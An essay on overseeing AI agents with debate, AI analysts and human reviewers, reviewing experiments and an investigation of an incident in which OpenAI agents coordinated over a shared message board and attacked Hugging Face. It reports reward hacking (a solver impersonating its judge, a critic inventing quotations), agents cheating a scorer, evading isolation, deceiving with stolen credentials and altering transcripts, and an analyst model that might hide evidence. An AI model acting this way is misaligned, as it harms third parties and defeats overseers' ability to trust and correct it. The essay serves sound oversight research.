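The guarantees may also be hard to use in training. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, that is 1/4,096, and distinguishing such a small advantage from noise would take a great many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' original theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the error. The result assumes that the human's final judgement is right, so it does not hold if the debaters can mislead the judge.

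### Early experiments

Debate is again usually compared with consultancy, often with the lone adviser arguing for the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests of debate. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between strong models helped both human judges and weaker model judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Later that year Kenton and colleagues included tasks with no hidden text, and on those tasks debate did not consistently do better than a judge answering without help.

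The gains from debate came mostly from experiments in which the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. Missing evidence is part of an overseer's problem, and two opponents quoting from a document the judge can't see are likely to reveal more of it than one adviser would. But an overseer may have every file and still not understand them, and the early results are much less promising for that problem.

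### When people are the judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after three rounds of debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions. Copies of GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. The study ran 448 sessions of each method.

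Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so the results can also be used to measure how much judges depended on it. When the published subgroups are combined, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of those where it argued for a wrong one. This gives a D of about 0.47 on the earlier measure of dependence. Of the judges who had the right answer before a consultant argued against it, only 49% still had it afterwards.

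Debate's advantage in these figures depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would reach better verdicts than they did with debate. An overseer with a generally reliable analyst might therefore lose accuracy by switching to debate. The comparison favours debate when nobody knows how reliable the analyst is, or when an analyst with a good record might mislead the overseer on a critical case.

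Carro and colleagues (October 2026) studied 507 human judgements in five conditions, again choosing participants so that about half began with a false general belief. Each question had two possible answers and concerned one of ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as *mirror life*. Participants read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, consultancy changed accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within the range of chance.

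The gain from debate is large, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When participants answered a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4% were right, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. However, in the combined data from the debate and group-discussion conditions, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An overseer could accept judges' answers when they are confident after a debate and send the other cases to an expert.

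Neither experiment trained the debaters to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied what a less scrupulous debater could achieve. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same evidence. In 64 of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical device: repeating an early framing, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

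The devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a device from one side to the other therefore changes the vote by about twice that, or 17 points. The four devices had similar estimated effects, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any one device. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using a device, and they were less likely than the others to vote for that side (48% against 63%).

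The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Training would select for the device in a similar way, though, since a debater would keep whatever tactics win. The study also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the order never changed within a story and the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

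Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Overseers may therefore do better if they ask debaters for something to inspect, although people who are good at these puzzles may also be more likely to look for physical evidence.

### Weaker models and juries

People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so developers would use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less reliably. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little. The small ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments. This fits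 Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

A jury of several judges might be harder to mislead than one. When Carro and colleagues grouped their human participants' verdicts and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised it to 65.3%. Discussion did not help in another condition, where the accuracy of people who talked the debate over in small groups went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

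A jury of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not do significantly better than a jury of three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In juries of three that did not have to agree, a judge who was alone in being right gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while a judge who was alone in being wrong switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. With seven judges from a mix of models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges were also given different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the gain.

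Shared errors explain much of this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Mixing model families helped less than it would have if the errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on deciding whether answers were correct, the best jury of three scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. Debate among the judges never beat the strongest of them judging alone.

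### Training by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used debaters that were not trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provided the first evidence that debate training can reduce *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to exploit errors in how its trainers score it, so its score rises while its work gets worse.

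Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and received the remaining share as its reward.

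Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by adding comments impersonating the judge to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's replies shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver did not develop these habits.

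The gain in peak accuracy was small. The model reached 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The impressive percentage amounts to about two more correct answers in every hundred. That accuracy held up as training continued is more important, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when performance has peaked and would not know when to stop.

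The critic also needed constraints. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. A critic instructed to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because agreeing earned no reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, although both sides argued in ways the researchers had not hoped for.

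Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the critic, it will exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues saw this problem in a similar experiment on easier mathematics, where accuracy rose but the critic won with spurious objections. It is therefore uncertain whether training makes debaters more honest, even when it improves the solutions. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because a judge can independently work through a short problem but not a five-year research plan.

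### When both debaters are copies of one model

Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Kenton et al. each used the same model for both debaters, which keeps them evenly matched. If one debater is much stronger, it may be able to lie in ways the other can't refute. Irving et al. also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily to prove to the judge.

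When two copies of an AI system debate, each can expose the other's lies because it has the same knowledge and gains by doing so. The overseer therefore depends less on the honesty of either copy. But their shared knowledge doesn't help them catch honest mistakes. If one copy wrongly believes a function is safe, the other probably believes so too, and the function never comes up in the debate.

Suppose an agent would normally get 20 of 100 components wrong, and could recognise 12 of those faults if it looked for them. Training against a copy of itself gives it a reason to fix those 12, because the copy would point them out. The number of correct components rises from 80 to 92, but the copy can't recognise the other eight faults either, so the overseer hears no serious objection and approves all 100. An equally able opponent whose mistakes were unrelated to the agent's would find about five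 of the eight.

Debates stay short because the judge accepts any statement both debaters agree on, but this makes errors the debaters share harder to catch. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters arguing over a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements and dispute whether a fourth follows. The judge can settle this by logic, without knowing what the terms mean. But if one of the agreed statements is false, the judge may reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. When the debaters are copies of the same model, their agreement adds little evidence that a statement is true, although to the judge it looks as if a hostile opponent has examined it and found nothing wrong.

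Debate between copies of a model therefore makes the overseer depend somewhat less on the agent's word and more on the model's ability to notice problems. An opponent from another developer should help to the extent that its errors differ from the agent's, but it also has to keep up with the agent. Kenton and colleagues found that using critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. A developer could train a different model against the agent from the start, but this would cost more, and nobody has yet shown how much it would help.

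The manager could measure the problem by planting faults in the software, including some that the model is known to miss, and counting how many the debaters raise. The manager would need another way to catch faults that neither debater raises, such as Bun's old test suite, which runs the same checks whether or not either debater has thought of them.

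## How far people defer to the analyst

An overseer who can check an analyst's report might not do so, or might check it and still miss a mistake. The case for analysts therefore depends partly on how people respond to an AI system's advice, which researchers can measure.

Researchers study over-reliance on wrong advice and also *under-reliance*, the failure to follow correct advice. They call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone. Such a team can still be bad at catching the AI's mistakes. In the following hypothetical example, an analyst gives verdicts on 100 software components and is right about 80 of them.

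| Who decides | Correct where the analyst is right (80) | Correct where the analyst is wrong (20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| The analyst alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The person with the analyst's advice | 76 | 6 | 82 |

With the advice, the person gets ten more components right and does better than the analyst. But they now see through only 6 of its 20 mistakes, half as many as they would have avoided without any help. The change in the person's accuracy is

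*q* × G − (1 − *q*) × L,

where *q* is the share of cases in which the analyst is right, G is the person's gain on those cases, and L is their loss on the others. Here that is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 percentage points. If the analyst were right 95% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, the improvement would be 17.5 points, although they would be no better at catching its mistakes. The more accurate the analyst, the less an average reveals about over-reliance.

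### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers need to know the right answers to score an overseer, but nobody knows them in the cases that worry researchers most. *Sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then grade the results.

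Bowman and colleagues published an early test with hopeful results in 2022, using answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions and questions about 5,000-word stories they had five minutes to look at, and could freely question an unreliable chat model. On the exam questions, individuals averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, which scored at most 65.6% by itself. On the stories, they averaged 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, which scored at most 66.9% by itself.

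The participants found sensible ways to check the model. Some asked it for a quotation from the story and then searched the text for that quotation. Others asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. But the results for each task come from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group who, without help, did better than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could learn which strategies worked, but nobody can do that for a real overseer.

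In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their exchange with the model went beyond one turn. They suggest that participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. Someone who does this can outperform the model without evaluating its arguments, but the advantage shrinks as models come to know whatever their overseers know. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, since participants may have talked longest about the questions they found hardest. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on the stories.

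In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose topics that few participants knew. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the model to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its initial answers.

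The next experiment allowed much more checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers read an AI model's answers to 48 questions, again 75% of them right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received the same model's list of points to look into. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%.

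Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after twenty minutes of research, even when it was wrong. The research should have exposed many of the wrong answers. Offering 39 of the participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this rise in confidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may feel surer of the conclusion. The manager of the Rust rewrite might confirm that an analyst named the right files and quoted the right test results, and then trust its unsupported claim that the software is ready.

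Scores varied widely among the ten people without AI help. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the spread suggests that choosing the right overseer could matter more than giving them an analyst.

### When the AI is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to MIT Sloan, where the research took place. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

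Both patterns are bad for overseers, because judging an agent's work is a decision, and overseers want an analyst mainly when it can judge the work better than they can. The result is less discouraging for recent systems, since Recchia and colleagues note that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. The comparison is also demanding, as the people in their first experiment did worse than the model but much better than they had done alone.

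People and AI systems can still be worth combining if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic cases, in which groups that included both medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because their mistakes tended to cancel out. This works best if everyone reaches a verdict separately, since a doctor who has already read the AI's diagnosis may repeat its mistake instead of offsetting it.

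### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how much an AI assistant should tell the people it helps. They used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini model. Careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about the claim and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual paid raters were right about 75.1%.

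The fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using human judgments for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the effect on individual raters' accuracy for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

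| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct, no clear change |
| A verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| A verdict and a confidence score | Better | Worse |
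| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% correct | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People over-relied on an AI fact-checker's verdict when it came with an explanation or a confidence score, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that improved people's accuracy when the fact-checker was right without reducing it when the fact-checker was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

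In a further round, raters who saw only this evidence judged the 280 sentences by majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Neither people nor the fact-checker did as well alone, so this is complementarity. But practice may explain part of the gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

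The 91.3% accuracy depended a good deal on AI. The fact-checker decided 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences, or 85%, with no human review. The published percentages imply that it got about 125 of these wrong, roughly three quarters of the remaining errors. People who review only the cases an analyst is unsure about never see its confident mistakes, and a deceptive analyst could avoid review by giving the same false verdict every time.

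The assistance also stopped helping as raters improved. In a later round, more practised raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help. Evidence no longer made them more accurate on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with verdicts and a confidence score made them less accurate. Tests on new reviewers may therefore not predict how an assistant will affect the same reviewers a few months later.

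Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for similar gains on a wider range of problems, including expert knowledge, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and majority votes of paid participants scored 49.9%. Dividing the questions between them according to confidence scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

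The researchers also tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident by showing them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Unlike the person in the hypothetical example, they did not become worse at catching the model's mistakes, but about two thirds of their improvement came from accepting the model's right answers.

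In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed people the parts it was unsure about. This helped with some reading and research questions but not with detecting deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model produced smaller questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about suspicious behaviour. An analyst that controls what people look at can mislead them even if everything it tells them is true.

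### Verdicts that people can check quickly

The analyst's verdict may do less harm if people can easily compare it with the original documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies lawsuits in which a debt buyer sues a debtor who does not respond. The company can win by default if its documents meet certain legal requirements. The court hears from only one interested party and has to find any defects itself, much like an overseer who has only an AI system's self-report.

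The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each of seven requirements and quotes the passages it relies on, with links to the original pages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review real cases from Los Angeles, with or without the assistant. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They were also usually a little more accurate than the assistant alone, but that difference was not statistically significant.

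Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unassisted students had decided correctly. The assistant did less harm than the verdicts in the fact-checking experiment, probably because its mistakes were easier to check. If the assistant reports that the debtor's last payment was on 4 December 2022, a student can open the page and read the date, whereas a rater checking a claim about the world may find that the sources disagree or are unreliable.

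Much of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good cases, which is less valuable to an overseer who mainly fears approving bad ones. The effect on finding defects varied by type. With the assistant, students found 17 of 18 cases in which the company had asked for more than it was entitled to, compared with 11 without it. But they found 12 of 19 defects in the evidence for the debtor's address, compared with 13 without it, and three of the six cases with gaps in the record of who had owned the debt, the same as without it. These numbers are small, but they illustrate that a quotation cannot reveal a problem the assistant has overlooked.

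### Conflicting opinions

Seeing an AI system argue both sides might remind people that it could be wrong. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants read the model's arguments for each answer before questioning the model. These participants were more accurate than the rest when the model's own answer was wrong. Overall, their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no clear benefit.

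Other attempts were less successful. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the raters who saw two opposing outputs did not over-rely on either one, but they did not benefit from seeing them. These raters may have ignored the outputs, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was right.

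All three experiments took both opinions from the same model, so they did not test whether a second analyst with different errors would help more. Showing the two opinions in random order would prevent one analyst from always having the advantage of going first.

### Getting people to check

Overseers could record their own judgement before they see the analyst's. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded an initial judgement, and many still endorsed wrong advice. Their initial answers were little better than guesses, so they had no firm opinion to defend. Judging first probably helps most when overseers know the subject well, which is also when they least need an analyst.

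Showing evidence without a verdict has better experimental support, but it requires evidence that people can take in. A rater can read a few quotations about one sentence, but someone must first select and interpret the evidence about a million lines of Rust. A list of the agent's actions does not replace that work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a clearer display of a web-browsing agent's actions, which sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

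Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors in an agent's work. An organisation can then give overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. An experiment with a coding agent suggests why this is necessary and how quickly its effect might fade. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults passed all the checks the researchers supplied. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

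Other tasks contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail. When a hidden fault came right after an obvious one, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, an occasional planted error will do little to keep a reviewer alert. It can still be used to measure how many faults the reviewer misses, and the reviewer's own confidence would be a poor guide to that number.

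A planted error measures different things depending on where it is planted. If the manager hides a fault in the software and the overseer rejects the software, the analyst may have found the fault without the overseer's help. To measure how much the overseer depends on the analyst, the manager would have to falsify some of the analyst's reports instead, and somebody would have to correct the resulting verdicts before anyone acted on them.

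### Losing the skill to check

Even a good checker may get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of a task, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to intervene when it fails. An overseer of AI agents also has to approve a long stream of requests, most of them harmless, and may stop reading them carefully.

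Training could make this worse. If developers count each approval as a success, agents will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those summaries give people fewer reasons to look closely. The same could happen to an analyst if its developer rewards it for reports that overseers accept.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of the research it cites concerns older kinds of automation, and the evidence on AI agents is still early. Its argument is compatible with the improvement among Jain and colleagues' raters if, as is commonly observed, people keep the skills they use. Those raters had to reach a verdict on every sentence, often without help, whereas someone who spends a year approving an analyst's conclusions gets much less practice.

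One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search engine results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes many actions that a person has to follow and authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not establish how much skill overseers will lose or how soon.

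Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and a rule that nobody should oversee work if they benefit from its approval. Practice without AI uses some of the time that AI analysts are supposed to save. Planted errors and records of how long people spend on each review would help detect a decline, but they acknowledge that employers could also use these measures for surveillance.

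### Paid raters and professional overseers

Most of these experiments recruited paid workers who spent a few minutes on each question and faced no consequences if they were wrong. A professional overseer usually knows the subject, has colleagues to consult and can order more tests, all of which should help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, while beginners fixed 17%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they fixed the fault as on those where they missed it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have produced quite different results.

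Professionals, however, may not have that much time. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to rule out default judgment. The law students had much less experience but had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Even without the assistant, they rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects of that kind. A manager deciding whether to buy an AI analyst might gain more by giving reviewers a checklist and six extra minutes per case.

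Overseeing an agent is also harder than most of the tasks in these experiments. A reviewer of the Rust rewrite has to judge a million lines of code, with no answer key to reveal a mistake later. The AI advisers in these studies were often wrong, and some argued for a false answer because researchers told them to, but none had learned from past reviews which errors its overseer was likely to miss.

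## AI analysts in real audits and investigations

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. They had no known correct answer to check their conclusions against. They also had far more evidence than they could read, and they used as an analyst an AI model that had taken part in the attack.

### The Hugging Face investigation

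That July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data. Roughly 30–40% of the exercises are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

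OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to read that much.

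The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free API credits from the company. They chose twelve subjects, such as whether any agent had tried to alert a human. For each subject, copies of the model went through the transcripts in sections, listed the relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read selected passages themselves, usually ones an analyst had pointed out.

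### Finding out what was missing

At first the investigators did not know how much of the evidence they had. In its early selections, OpenAI's staff had found about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much these left out, the investigators picked messages from the board at random and had analysts look for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysts found the agents behind only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages. The selection turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity.

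The check worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records. If no transcript showed an agent posting a given message, a transcript was probably missing, regardless of what OpenAI or the agents believed. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had accessed the board. Analysts could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

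In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra recalls that before the investigators had the fuller record, they had seen agents issue orders and vetoes but could not tell whether the agents were really coordinating or play-acting. With that record, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that carried it out. They learned that one agent had sent out hundreds of assignments, and that the attack had grown out of a large effort to fool the program that scored the exercises. They also discovered that agents had altered parts of some transcripts.

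GPT-5.6 Sol was the main analyst throughout, so better evidence probably explains most of this progress. Some of the progress may have come from the investigators having more time, and from OpenAI letting them process ten times as much text per minute by the third visit as on the first.

### What the analysts got wrong

While preparing a chart, one analyst left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were unsupported, although it did find some real conflicts between agents. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, but their writing was often hard to understand and they often did not highlight the most important findings.

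METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had already found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Better instructions helped somewhat during the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors.

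Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the incident was not easy to understand even though the analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying. Each analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the record, and analysts may have had trouble getting useful work out of the copies they delegated to. An analyst that can competently judge one agent may therefore struggle to understand the combined activity of 1,200 agents.

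Some of the analysts' work was easy to check. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysts estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check the time. The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and comparing them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the estimates matched them well. The test was less informative about stretches with few known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the investigators knew where the estimates needed more caution.

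The investigators had no comparable test for an analyst's explanation of what an agent was trying to do. They could read the passage the analyst quoted, but the agents wrote in a compressed shorthand that was hard to interpret without a lot of context. They asked for arguments with evidence and checked the most important claims by hand. They acknowledge that they otherwise had to defer substantially to the analysts.

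### An analyst that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Most of the others were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had shut it down.

The analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval "from the board". The board was the message board, so the approval came from other agents that were cheating. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed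 to the robbery.

The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst lied. A model may adopt the point of view of whatever it reads, in which case an analyst from another company might do the same. The investigators also suspected errors in the opposite direction, such as summaries that made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

However, the investigators doubt that they would have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had been hiding evidence. METR's May report had found that agents often acted deceptively on hard tasks, and this model had just cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew was unwanted. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that their method was "completely not robust" to an analyst that held back the most worrying material.

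This matters most for what the analysts did not find. They reported that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, that none did alert one, and that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people. Anyone with the transcripts can confirm that an agent wrote a misleading description, but the claim that such deception was rare depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having reported what it saw. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's researchers had the same impression and that their own monitoring had found nothing notable by then, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

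OpenAI also supplied the evidence and the analyst, and it could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators took no payment, but they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

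### What people could not have found unaided

Despite these faults, the analysts helped three people reconstruct most of a very complicated incident in six days. The investigators say that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in that time.

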